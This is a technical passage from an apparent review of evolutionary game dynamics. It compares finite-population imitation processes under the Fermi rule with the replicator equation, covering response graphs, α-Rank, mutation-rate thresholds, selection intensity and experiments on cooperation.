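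The conflict arises because imitation has absorbing states. Sandholm removes them by adding committed agents, at least one for each strategy, who never switch. A strategy that all other players have abandoned can then return by copying, even without mutation. The chance that a player in an otherwise uniform population meets a committed agent falls only as 1/N, while the chance of leaving the mixture falls exponentially with N. A large population therefore settles on the mixture, whether mutation goes to zero before N grows, goes to zero afterwards, or is absent. A fixed number of committed agents is enough, even though their share of the population vanishes as N grows.

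Noisy best-response rules, such as the logit rule, have no absorbing states. Sandholm proves in *Orders of Limits for Stationary Distributions, Stochastic Dominance, and Stochastic Stability* that, in two-strategy games under these rules, the long-run behaviour is the same whether the noise goes to zero first or the population grows first.

For imitation without committed agents, the modeller has to choose whether to let the population size N grow first or let the mutation rate go to zero first. Sandholm reports that Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson favour letting N grow first in economic models, because people experiment and make mistakes fairly often. Letting the mutation rate go to zero first may suit genetic mutations, which can be extremely rare.

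The formulas assume that players compare expected payoffs, as if they had played infinitely many games before each decision to copy. With finitely many random opponents, payoffs also depend on chance. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, prove that if copying probabilities depend continuously on payoffs, fixation probabilities approach those for expected payoffs as the number of games per decision grows. The Fermi rule meets this condition at every finite β, so the time shares of the embedded chain converge as well.

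Without continuity, even a little luck can change the outcome. In one example, three players all switch to whichever strategy earned more on average. Strategy 1 earns 3 against itself and 4 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 2 against strategy 1 and 6 against itself. When one player uses strategy 1, the expected payoffs tie, and the rule resolves ties in favour of strategy 2. If players compare expected payoffs and mutation is rare, the population spends half its time with each strategy, because a change in either direction takes two simultaneous mutations. If payoffs instead come from a large but finite number of games, luck breaks the tie in favour of strategy 1 about half the time. One mutation is then enough to reach strategy 1, but returning to strategy 2 still takes two, so the population spends nearly all its time with strategy 1.

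## What do the two approaches have in common when selection is very strong?

With the population size N fixed, every fixation probability approaches a limit as β grows. As before, S_i = Δ_1 + … + Δ_i is the mutants' accumulated payoff advantage, with S_0 = 0, and a single mutant takes over with probability 1/Σ exp(−βS_i), where the sum runs from i = 0 to N − 1. As β grows, terms with positive S_i tend to zero, terms with S_i = 0 stay at 1, and terms with negative S_i grow without bound. The fixation probability therefore tends to zero if any S_i is negative, and otherwise to 1/n, where n is the number of S_i that equal zero.

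As selection becomes infinitely strong, only three kinds of invasion in the optional Prisoner's Dilemma still have a nonzero probability of success. A single defector among cooperators takes over with probability 1, as does a single loner among defectors. A single cooperator among loners takes over with probability 1/2, because cooperators have an advantage only once there are at least two of them. The embedded chain then spends 50% of its time with loners and 25% each with cooperators and defectors, at any population size. With 50 players and β = 1, it spent 76% of its time with loners.

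The surviving moves form a directed graph, which largely determines the chain's long-run behaviour. Part of the same graph carries over to the replicator equation.

### Response graphs and sink components

The response graph is easiest to draw when each role in the game, such as buyer or seller, has its own population. The graph has a node for every profile, which is a list of one strategy for each role. An arrow leads from one profile to another if they differ in only one player's strategy and that player earns at least as much in the second. If the player earns the same in both, there are arrows in both directions.

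A sink component is a set of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows, with no arrow leaving the set. Every game has at least one, and a random walk along the arrows eventually enters one and stays there. A sink component with a single profile is a strict Nash equilibrium. Biggar and Shames (2025) list several other names for these objects in *Preference graphs*, including "preference graph" for the graph and "sink equilibria" for its sink components. They note that a program can find all sink components in time proportional to the size of the graph.

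With a separate population for each player, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one sink component, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Snowdrift also has two, each with one population cooperating and the other defecting.

### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses this graph to rank game-playing AI agents. Each agent is a strategy, and the payoffs are the agents' results against one another. Every player role has a population of N individuals who copy one another by the Fermi rule, and mutations are rare. A profile's score is the long-run share of time the embedded chain spends in it.

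Individuals play only against members of other populations. While a mutant spreads in one population, rare mutation keeps all the others uniform, so everyone in the changing population faces the same opponents. The mutant's payoff advantage Δ is therefore the same whether it has one copy or N − 1, and the formula for a constant payoff difference applies:

ρ = (1 − exp(−βΔ))/(1 − exp(−βNΔ)), or 1/N if Δ = 0.

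As β grows, ρ tends to 1 if the switch raises the payoff, stays at 1/N if it leaves the payoff unchanged, and falls to zero if it lowers it. In this limit, the chain moves only along the arrows of the response graph. Within a sink component, this random walk is a Markov-Conley chain, in which all strict improvements are equally likely and neutral moves are less likely by a common factor, here 1/N. (Omidshafiei and colleagues write α for β and m for N.)

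Consider a version of a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| row 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| row 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

At (row 1, column 1), the only profitable switch is the column player's move to column 2. The row player then prefers row 2, after which the column player prefers column 3, and so on. After six switches, the populations are back at (row 1, column 1). Every switch from the three profiles with payoffs (0, 0) is profitable and leads into this cycle, and no profitable switch leads out of the cycle, so its six profiles form the only sink component.

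A mutant can appear in either population with either of the two strategies that population is not using, so there are four equally likely mutants. Under very strong selection, at each of the six profiles in the cycle, one of these mutants takes over and the other three fail. It therefore takes four mutants on average to leave each profile, and the populations spend one sixth of the time at each.

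If the graph has several sink components, the chain at infinite β stays in the first one it enters, so it has no unique long-run distribution. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore use a large but finite β, which they raise until the ranking stops changing. In their test on 56 training snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero, the final snapshot ranked highest with a score of 0.39, but one from 86% of the way through training outranked several later ones. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025) applies the method to agents that solve a graph-colouring task together.

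For symmetric games, α-Rank also has a single-population version, which keeps Δ constant by comparing only what the two players earn against each other. In zero-sum games this only rescales β, because the difference in averaged payoffs is also constant. In social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, T is greater than S, so a defector always earns more than the cooperator it meets, and this version selects defection in all three. Averaged payoffs, by contrast, select cooperation in the Stag Hunt with R = 6, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2 when there are 100 players.

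### Conley's theorem

The replicator equation has no mutation and no random steps, so comparing it with the graph requires a definition of long-run behaviour that applies to both. Omidshafiei and colleagues use one from the mathematician Charles Conley. It considers routes that follow a flow but may include jumps smaller than ε, with at least a time T between jumps. A point is chain recurrent if such a route leads back to it however small ε and however large T. Two chain recurrent points belong to the same chain component if such routes connect them in both directions, again for every ε and T.

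By Conley's theorem, every state of a flow on a closed and bounded space is either chain recurrent or transient. Some continuous function decreases along every path through the transient states and is constant on each chain component, so every path approaches the chain recurrent states. In a sense, every game therefore has a potential that decreases along the flow, provided that whole chain components take the place of equilibria.

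In Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, the replicator equation for two populations has a single chain component, the whole space. A coordination game has five: the four pure profiles and the mixed rest point. Only two of the five are sinks, meaning that small jumps cannot lead from them to another component. (Omidshafiei and colleagues at one point give five as the number of Markov-Conley chains in this game, but there are two.)

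Small jumps play the same role in the replicator equation as rare mutants do in the finite population. At a pure profile, a jump can introduce a tiny share of a strategy that earns more, and the flow then carries that population to the next profile. If the two strategies earn the same, every mixture of them is a rest point, and many small jumps can move the population from one strategy to the other. The replicator equation with small jumps can therefore follow every path in the response graph.

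### When attractors match the graph

An attractor is a set that draws in all nearby states and contains no smaller set that does the same. Omidshafiei and colleagues show that every sink chain component that is an attractor contains at least one sink component of the response graph. With separate populations and suitable coordinates, the replicator equation preserves the volume of any region of mixed states, whereas an attractor would shrink the region around it. An attractor must therefore include states in which some strategy is missing. Repeating the argument with the remaining strategies shows that the attractor contains a pure profile. It must then also contain everything that can be reached from that profile along the arrows of the response graph.

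They add that the result holds for other equations that preserve volume, never bring back missing strategies and move towards the better of two strategies with fixed payoffs. The Fermi rule's mean-field equation satisfies all three conditions at every β. When the coordinates are logarithms of ratios of strategy shares, the terms that could change the volume cancel because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that sink chain components always exist under the replicator equation. Each contains at least one sink component of the response graph and that component's content, the set of mixtures that produce only profiles from the component when one player is drawn from each population. The sink chain component equals this content if the sink component consists of all combinations of some set of strategies for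 each player, as a strict Nash equilibrium does.

Zero-sum games also match exactly. Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, show that the only attractor is the content of the graph's only sink component. The proof is short for a symmetric game with one population, where the nodes are strategies and an arrow points to the winner of each pair. Let H be the sink component, x_H its total share and M_hq the payoff of h against q. Payoffs between members of H cancel, which leaves

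dx_H/dt = Σ x_h x_q M_hq, summed over h in H and q outside H.

Every strategy outside H loses to every strategy inside it, so all the terms are positive, and H takes over.

Outside zero-sum games, the volume argument can fail for a single population. In Snowdrift with one population, the even mixture is an attractor and contains no pure profile. With two populations, the same mixture is unstable, and the population that starts out slightly more cooperative ends up cooperating while the other defects. A modeller therefore needs to know how many populations there are before reading the replicator equation's attractors off a response graph.

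### Two sink components in one attractor

In 2022, Biggar and Shames conjectured that sink components and attractors always correspond one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. Their three-player counterexample contains a smaller game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if the number of 1s is odd and nothing if it is even. From (0, 0, 0), any player gains by switching, but after one switch the number of 1s is odd and nobody gains by switching again, so no path of profitable switches within this smaller game leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

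Under the replicator equation, all three populations can change together. If each has the same share w of players who choose 1, then

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right side is never negative, so w rises from near 0 towards 1/2. It stops there, but an arbitrarily small perturbation moves it past 1/2, and it then rises to 1. Any attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must therefore also contain (1, 1, 1). In the full game, additional strategies put these two profiles in different sink components, so one attractor contains profiles from both components.

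The mean-field equation for the Fermi rule has the same problem at every β, because it only replaces (2w − 1)² with tanh(β(2w − 1)²/2). The embedded chain behaves differently because the route passes through states in which all three populations are mixed, and rare mutation never produces such states.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also built a two-player game with two sink components but only one attractor. For two-player games, they give a sufficient condition, based on payoff sizes, for a sink component to match an attractor. The condition applies to every choice of two strategies per player for which exactly three of the four resulting profiles belong to the component. It requires that the gains each player would make by switching alone from the profile diagonally opposite the missing one never add up to a positive total. If the condition holds, the content of the component is an attractor.

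*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proves that a sink component consisting of a single cycle is always an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the payoff sizes and with any number of players. One example is Shapley's game, whose six-profile cycle attracts nearby populations for all payoffs that put each player's options in the same order. For cycles that are not sink components, stability does depend on payoff sizes, and the paper gives an efficient test for it.

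Even in Shapley's game, the two models match only in which profiles the populations visit and in what order. In the embedded chain, the populations spend a sixth of the time at each profile. Under the replicator equation with the payoffs in the table, each stay near a profile lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before. The latest stay therefore always makes up a large part of the total time, and the share of time spent near each profile never converges.

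### What the graph leaves out

The response graph records which of two payoffs is larger, but not by how much. Omidshafiei and colleagues illustrate the effect of this omission with a biased rock-paper-scissors game whose Nash equilibrium is 1/16 rock, 5/8 paper and 5/16 scissors. A zero-sum game has this equilibrium if rock wins 1 from scissors, paper wins 0.5 from rock and scissors win 0.1 from paper. Under the replicator equation, the average shares over time approach the equilibrium. In single-population α-Rank, the share of time the population spends at each strategy approaches a third as β goes to infinity, because every winning mutant is then certain to take over. With 50 players and β = 1, the population spends 19% of its time at rock, 67% at paper and 14% at scissors. Paper lasts longest because scissors have only a small advantage over it.

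The arrows also do not show how the populations divide between several sink components. In a two-population Stag Hunt with R = 6, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2, 84% of starting points lead to mutual cooperation under the replicator equation and 16% to mutual defection. In the embedded chain, the ratio of time at mutual cooperation to time at mutual defection is exp(2β(N − 1)), or about 18,000 for N = 50 and β = 0.1. Mutual cooperation is harder to leave because a cooperator who switches alone loses 3, while a defector who switches alone loses 1. The graph is the same for all Stag Hunts, including those in which the chain favours defection.

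An attractor can also be larger than the set where typical paths end. In a zero-sum example from Biggar and Shames's 2023 paper, raising one payoff from 3 to 4 changes which strategies survive from mixed starting points, but the graph and the attractor stay the same.

Waiting times are missing too. In the two-population Stag Hunt with N = 50, a lone cooperator takes over one of two defecting populations with probability 0.0007 at β = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁻²² at β = 1. Stronger selection brings the chain closer to the graph, but the chain also takes longer to favor one sink component over another.

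In a single population, a stable mixture of strategies can delay a takeover even when its probability stays above zero as selection becomes very strong. In the earlier Snowdrift game with 20 players, the probability that a defector takes over a population of cooperators tends to 1 as β grows, but the time this takes grows roughly as exp(3.8β).

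## How do the mutation rate and the intensity of selection change the answer?

With three or more strategies, changing the mutation rate μ or the intensity of selection β can change which strategy is most common in the long run, even if the payoffs stay the same. Here μ is the probability that the focal player adopts a strategy at random in a given step instead of comparing payoffs. The embedded chain assumes that mutation is vanishingly rare, and many results for finite populations also assume very weak or very strong selection.

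### How rare must mutation be?

Fudenberg and Imhof proved that the chain becomes exact as the mutation rate goes to zero, but their theorem gives no threshold. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues derived one in *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011) for two-strategy games under the Fermi rule, where a mutating player always switches to the other strategy. They measure the chain's error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate probabilities of all N + 1 states. The chain gives mixed populations zero probability, so when mutation is rare, the error is essentially the share of time the population is mixed.

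To first order, this share is μ multiplied by a sum that reflects how long mutants and residents coexist. In dominance and coordination games the sum grows no faster than N ln N, whereas in coexistence games it grows exponentially. Wu and colleagues conclude that a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is sufficient except in coexistence games, where the rate must be below e^(−N)/√N. The table compares these thresholds with the mutation rates at which the population is mixed 5% of the time, using the payoffs from the opening section:

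| | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(N ln N) | 0.0051 | 0.0022 |
| e^(−N)/√N | 2.7 × 10⁻²³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| mixed 5% of the time: no selection | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| mixed 5% of the time: Prisoner's Dilemma, β = 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| mixed 5% of the time: Snowdrift, β = 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The thresholds show how the permissible mutation rate scales with N. The permissible rate itself is the threshold multiplied by the error one is willing to accept. At μ = 0.0022, a population of 100 playing this Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed about 31% of the time.

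The threshold for coexistence games is even less usable as a literal number. Wu and colleagues obtain e^(−N) by setting β to one and treating the payoffs as being of order one. The exponent in their full expression depends on the payoffs and, for large N, matches the exponent in the waiting time for fixation. In the Snowdrift game at β = 1, this exponent is about N/4, so the permissible mutation rate is far higher than e^(−N)/√N, though still tiny.

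If β falls as the population grows, so that Nβ stays near one, selection no longer maintains the mixture for an exponentially long time. A mutation rate of order 1/(N ln N) is then small enough in coexistence games too. For more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the same threshold applies if no combination of strategies has a stable mixture.

### Adding mixtures to the chain

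When a stable mixture lasts too long for the embedded chain, one remedy is to add the mixture as a separate state. For the Snowdrift game with 50 players, β = 1 and μ = 10⁻⁶, the enlarged chain has three states: all-D, all-C and the mixture.

- A cooperator mutant appears among defectors once every million steps on average and establishes the mixture with probability 0.60, so all-D lasts about 1.7 million steps.
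- A defector mutant among cooperators establishes it with probability 0.63, so all-C lasts about 1.6 million steps.
- The mixture lasts about 12 million steps and then gives way to all-D seven times out of eight.

Balancing the flows shows that the population spends 88% of its time in the mixture, 11% in all-D and 1.5% in all-C. The two-state chain gives 88% for all-D and 12% for all-C. That is the right ratio between the uniform states, but the chain leaves out the mixture, where the population spends most of its time.

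With two strategies, the full process has only 51 states and can be solved directly. The enlarged chain is useful when there are more strategies and the full process is too large. A mutant of a third strategy may then arrive while two others coexist. Its chance of spreading depends on its payoff against that mixture, and if it succeeds, the population moves to another uniform state or another mixture. The stable rest points of the mean-field equation show which mixtures to include as states in the chain. The method still requires the population to settle between mutations, and it becomes less accurate if mixtures are short-lived or mutants arrive in quick succession.

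### Frequent mutation and the replicator-mutator equation

At high mutation rates, a better starting point is to add mutation to the deterministic equation. If a mutating player chooses each of n strategies with equal probability, the mean-field equation for the Fermi rule becomes

dx_i/dt = (1 − μ) x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(β(π_i − π_j)/2) + μ(1/n − x_i).

The last term pushes every share towards 1/n. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* uses the two-strategy version in which a mutating player always switches, so the last term is μ(1 − 2x). In a large population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma at β = 1, mutation keeps replacing the cooperators that selection removes, and this version predicts 2% cooperators at μ = 0.01 and 19% at μ = 0.1.

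Under weak selection, dividing by β/2 gives the replicator-mutator equation, which is the replicator equation with a mutation term:

dx_i/dτ = (1 − μ) x_i (π_i − ⟨π⟩) + (2μ/β)(1/n − x_i).

Here τ is time multiplied by β/2. The strength of mutation relative to selection is 2μ/β, so a mutation rate of 0.01 hardly matters at β = 1 but outweighs selection at β = 0.01.

A finite population follows this equation more closely when mutation is frequent, because lost strategies return almost at once and the population seldom stays uniform. In their paper on large but finite populations, Traulsen and colleagues calculated that, with two strategies and no selection, the population is most often at or near a uniform state when the mutation rate is below 1/(N + 2), and at or near an even mix when it is above. The corresponding rate for the Fermi rule at β = 0 is 1/(2N + 1), because half of all comparisons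 lead to no copying. At this rate, all N + 1 states are equally likely. For N = 100 it is 0.005, about a hundred times the rate at which the embedded chain has an error of 5%. Between these two rates, neither the embedded chain nor the equation is a reliable approximation.

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) simulated mutation rates from 0.0001 to nearly 1 in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*. Groups of five, drawn from 100 players, play a public goods game. Each cooperator pays 1 into a pool, which is tripled and divided equally among the group. Punishers also contribute, and pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1. In some versions, players can stay out as loners for a fixed payoff of 1. Selection is infinitely strong, and when two players' payoffs are equal, a coin toss decides whether one copies the other.

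When mutation is rare, fixation probabilities determine the outcome:

- With cooperators and defectors only, defectors prevail.
- Adding punishers doesn't help. Among punishers, ordinary cooperators earn the same and can take over by drift, after which defectors invade.
- Adding both punishers and loners makes punishers the most common. They hold 94% of the time, and the other three strategies hold about 2% each.

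In the last case, loners replace defectors, which gives cooperators and punishers a new chance to invade. Punishers then last a long time because cooperators can replace them only by drift.

At high mutation rates, cooperators become the most common strategy whenever punishment is possible, with or without loners. In a large population without loners, a defector earns 0.4 − 4x_P more than a cooperator, where x_P is the share of punishers. The 0.4 is the net cost of contributing, and 4x_P is the expected fine from four co-players. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors once punishers exceed 10%. At μ = 0.5, random choice alone keeps each strategy at one sixth of the population or more, so punishers stay above that threshold. Cooperators also earn more than punishers, who bear the cost of punishing.

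At mutation rates around 0.2, Traulsen and colleagues found two stable mixtures, one mostly defectors and one mostly cooperators. Noise can move the population between them. They also say that taking the population size to infinity and then the mutation rate to zero essentially recovers the replicator equation. But they use an infinite intensity of selection, so the limit depends only on the sign of each payoff difference and is the mean-field equation at β = ∞.

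In the public goods game with punishers, the embedded chain predicts that defectors are the most frequent, but cooperators lead at high mutation rates. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) suggests that the chain can predict how often each strategy is the most frequent one, whatever the mutation rate. These results show that this does not hold for every game, though it may hold for some.

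Even in an infinite population, mutation can change the outcome qualitatively. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, always defect dominates under the standard replicator equation. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) finds that adding mutation produces cycles or stable spirals with substantial cooperation, under various assumptions about which strategy mutates into which. The replicator-mutator equation therefore describes a large population with frequent mutation well, but the plain replicator equation may not.

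### Which strategy is most common under weak selection?

With two strategies that mutate at the same rate, neither μ nor β affects which has the larger long-run average share. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) proved this for the Fermi rule in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*. The strategy that replaces the other more often when mutation is rare has the larger share at every mutation rate. If A and B replace each other equally often, A's payoff advantage with j A-players is the negative of its advantage with N − j, so the process is symmetric and each strategy averages half the population. Raising A's payoffs then lifts its average share above half.

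With three or more strategies, the ranking can depend on μ even when selection is very weak. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, calculate the average shares for large N and small Nβ. They use two numbers for each strategy k:

L_k = (1/n) Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)

H_k = (1/n) Σ_j a_kj − (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j a_ij.

L_k averages the risk-dominance comparisons between k and each strategy. L_k determines the ranking when mutation is rare, because takeovers then involve only two strategies at a time. H_k is the payoff of k in a population with equal shares of all strategies, minus the population's average payoff. H_k determines the ranking when mutation is frequent, because all shares then stay near 1/n.

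In between, the ranking follows L_k + θH_k, and the average share of strategy k is approximately

(1/n) × [1 + βN(1 − μ)(L_k + θH_k)/((1 + θ)(2 + θ))].

For the Fermi rule as defined here, θ = 2Nμ. Antal and colleagues have θ = Nμ because in their version of pairwise comparison, one of the two players always copies the other.

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with loners, who earn nothing and give nothing to others:

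| | against C | against D | against loner |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| defector | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| loner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Defectors always earn more than cooperators here, except when everyone else is a loner and both earn nothing. The replicator equation therefore leads any mixture of all three strategies to defection. Yet L_k is 8/3 for cooperators, 4/3 for defectors and −4 for loners, so cooperators are the most common under weak selection and rare mutation. Cooperators gain enough more than defectors from replacing loners to outweigh their disadvantage against defectors. H_k is 1 for cooperators and 5/3 for defectors, so defectors become the most common once θ exceeds 2, which with 100 players means μ above 0.01.

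Frequent mutation can also make a strategy the most common even though it loses to another in a direct contest. In a second example, the first strategy is the only stable outcome of the replicator equation and dominates the third when only those two are present. Under weak selection, the first strategy is the most common when mutation is rare, but the third is the most common when mutation is frequent. Antal and colleagues simulated this game using a Moran process with 30 players and found excellent agreement with the formula.

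The third example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the strategies always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. When mutation is rare, the average share of always cooperate never exceeds one third. When mutation is frequent and the game lasts ten rounds, it exceeds one third if the benefit of cooperation is more than 4.33 times the cost.

*Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) still uses such approximations. It samples strategies whose next move depends only on the previous round, and calculates their long-run shares for rare mutation and weak selection. Each strategy's share is 1/K, where K is the number of sampled strategies, plus a correction proportional to β. The correction depends on how much better the strategy is at replacing the others than they are at replacing it.

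### How stronger selection changes the ranking

Such a ranking needn't hold at larger β. The embedded chain gives these time shares for the game with loners when N = 100:

| β | cooperators | defectors | loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.1 | below 0.01% | over 99.9% | below 0.01% |

Cooperators stop being the most common strategy at β ≈ 0.003. As selection strengthens, their large advantage over loners matters less, because a defector's smaller advantage is then also enough for it to take over the population. The advantage of defectors over cooperators also makes it increasingly hard for cooperators to return.

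*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* gives a similar example with cooperators, defectors and punishers in a compulsory public goods game. When mutation is rare, punishers are the most common strategy under weak selection, but defectors become more common than punishers at moderate intensities. This happens in the Moran process with either linear or exponential fitness, and therefore also under the Fermi rule.

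Checking only the two extremes of β can also miss rank changes. The same paper proves that for any chosen β, and a large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which all strategies have equal shares at β = 0 and as β goes to infinity, yet two of them swap ranks at the chosen β. Rank changes also occur in games with random payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, about a quarter of such games with three strategies have at least one, and the probability rises quickly with the number of strategies. A weak-selection ranking of many strategies is therefore unlikely to hold in full at every intensity.

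The two limits can give different results because under weak selection the sizes of the risk-dominance differences add up, while under strong selection the direction of each difference matters more than its size. One large advantage can therefore compensate for several small disadvantages when selection is weak.

With only two strategies, the Fermi rule preserves the ranking at every β, even in games with more than two players. This result depends on the copying rule. The paper describes a three-player game in which the two strategies swap ranks when the error function replaces the Fermi function, although the two curves look almost the same.

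### What values do people show?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured both parameters in an experiment with 400 students (*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, 2010). Groups of 16 played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid whose edges were joined. Each player chose one action per round to use against all four neighbours. The payoffs per neighbour were R = €0.30, S = €0, T = €0.40 and P = €0.10. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 they changed every round.

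The estimates come from 5,760 decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the Fermi function to the probability of switching, using the payoff difference to the best-earning neighbour who had acted differently. They found β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro with payoffs summed over four neighbours, which is equivalent to 4.8 per euro with averaged payoffs. A defector earns €0.10 more per neighbour than a cooperator with the same neighbours, so the fitted function gives the cooperator a 62% chance of copying the defector. Payoffs clearly influenced players, but they often did not copy the best performer. Traulsen and colleagues warn that weak-selection results may not apply at this intensity.

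The mutation estimates come from players whose four neighbours had all acted as they had, so they had no different action to copy. Cooperators still switched with probability 0.28 (45 cases) and defectors with probability 0.25 (1,400 cases). These rates are more than ten times 1/(N ln N), which is 0.023 for a population of 16, and well above 1/(2N + 1), which is 0.03. If these switches count as mutation, the embedded chain describes such groups poorly.

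Treating all the switches as random mutation is a simplification, because some may have been deliberate. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators might defect to exploit them, or because she expects someone else to defect soon.

The rates also changed during the game. In the first round of updating, 38% of choices did not fit the rule of imitating the best performer, and this share fell by about 4% per round. Since a random choice between two actions fits the rule half the time, simulated players initially had to choose at random in about 76% of decisions to reproduce the data. With so much random choice, fixed neighbours made little difference. Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and declined similarly.

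The Fermi rule fit the data only roughly. It assumes that at equal payoffs a cooperator is as likely to copy a defector as the reverse. When Traulsen and colleagues fitted the two directions separately, with an extra term for spontaneous switching, the imitation term at equal payoffs was 0.53 for cooperators and 0.31 for defectors, a difference that a single β cannot describe.

Later work tested the learning models more directly. Grujic, Rohl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent strategy updating in spatial and non-spatial behavioral experiments*, returned to the data from the 400 players and concluded that they updated their strategies consistently in both treatments, in a way that did not promote cooperation. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* compares a newer experiment with replicator dynamics, best-response dynamics, a stochastic birth-death process and introspection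 dynamics, in which players consider their own alternative actions instead of copying others. The replicator equation, started with equal shares of all strategies, did not accurately predict where participants ended up.

The intensity of selection may itself evolve. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* models players whose sensitivity to payoffs, β, evolves under introspection dynamics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this sensitivity keeps rising from a starting value of β = 0. These players do not imitate others, so the result does not give a value of β for the Fermi rule, but it casts doubt on treating weak selection as a natural default.

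### What mutation does to direct reciprocity

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can depend heavily on which mutants can appear. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) studies eight strategies, each defined by its first move, its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection. If every strategy can mutate into every other, tit-for-tat is the most common over a wide range of β. If a mutation can change only one of the three choices, always defect overtakes tit-for-tat at a much lower β. Tit-for-tat differs from always defect in both its first move and its reply to cooperation, so under this restriction a population of defectors can't produce it in one mutation. Mutation is rare in both cases, so the loss of cooperation is due entirely to the restriction.

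*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) compares frequent mutation with the rare-mutation limit. It proves that for certain sets of two or three strategies, cooperation in this limit tends to either 0 or 1 as the population grows, because the population settles on a single strategy. With frequent mutation, many strategies are present at once, and the paper finds more cooperation.

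In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) extends this work to larger populations and four kinds of game. His players use the Fermi rule, and their strategies give a probability of cooperating for each possible outcome of the previous one or two rounds. Mutants are random, but many of their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With 100 players and μ = 0.0001, payoffs remain low in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. With 1,000 players and μ = 0.01, strategies that remember one round reach the maximum payoff in all the Prisoner's Dilemmas and Stag Hunts he tested, but not in most Snowdrift games. Strategies that remember two rounds reach the maximum in nearly all the games.

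Nowak examined the effect of mutation most closely in a donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player pays a cost to give the partner a benefit. Even when the cost was 95% of the benefit, 1,000 players at β = 100 spent nearly all their time cooperating if μ was between 0.005 and 0.05. Below 0.0001 they spent more time defecting than cooperating, and above 0.05 they were mostly in an intermediate state. The range in which cooperation prevails is far above 1/(N ln N), which is 0.00014 for N = 1,000, and therefore far above the rates at which a rare-mutation model could be accurate.

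Mutation shortens periods of defection in populations of every size studied, because it introduces the reciprocal strategies that can invade defectors. Its effect on periods of cooperation depends on population size. As in the four-strategy game discussed earlier, cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, more mutation shortens cooperative periods. In populations of 500 or 1,000, it can maintain a diverse group of reciprocal strategies that slows this drift, so cooperative periods stay the same length or become longer until μ is too high.

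The spontaneous switching rate of about 0.25 in the laboratory is above Nowak's cooperative range, but the two rates measure different things. The students switched between cooperating and defecting in the next round, while a mutation in Nowak's model replaces a player's whole rule for responding to earlier rounds. A tit-for-tat player can therefore switch between cooperation and defection without mutating.

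## What have studies of social dilemmas found when they used both approaches?

Several studies apply the replicator equation and a finite-population process to the same payoffs. The two analyses usually differ in more than population size, because the finite process also has mutation, a particular β, or a fixed starting point. In the models below, the mutation rate accounts for more of the disagreement than population size does.

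### Punishment in an optional public goods game

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (*Via Freedom to Coercion*, 2007) asked how costly punishment could become established in a population without punishers. They used the optional public goods game from the previous section, with cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers. The calculations below keep their groups of five and their payoffs, in which a loner earns 1 and a punisher pays 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on a defector.

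According to the companion tutorial, EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, the original model is a Moran process. The Fermi rule leads to the same conclusion. At N = 100 and β = 1, with payoffs averaged over groups, only these moves between uniform populations have a fixation probability above 10⁻¹¹:

- A defector takes over from cooperators with probability 0.346.
- A loner takes over from defectors with probability 0.632.
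- A cooperator or a punisher takes over from loners with probability 0.134 each.
- Cooperators and punishers replace each other by neutral drift, with probability 0.01 in each direction.

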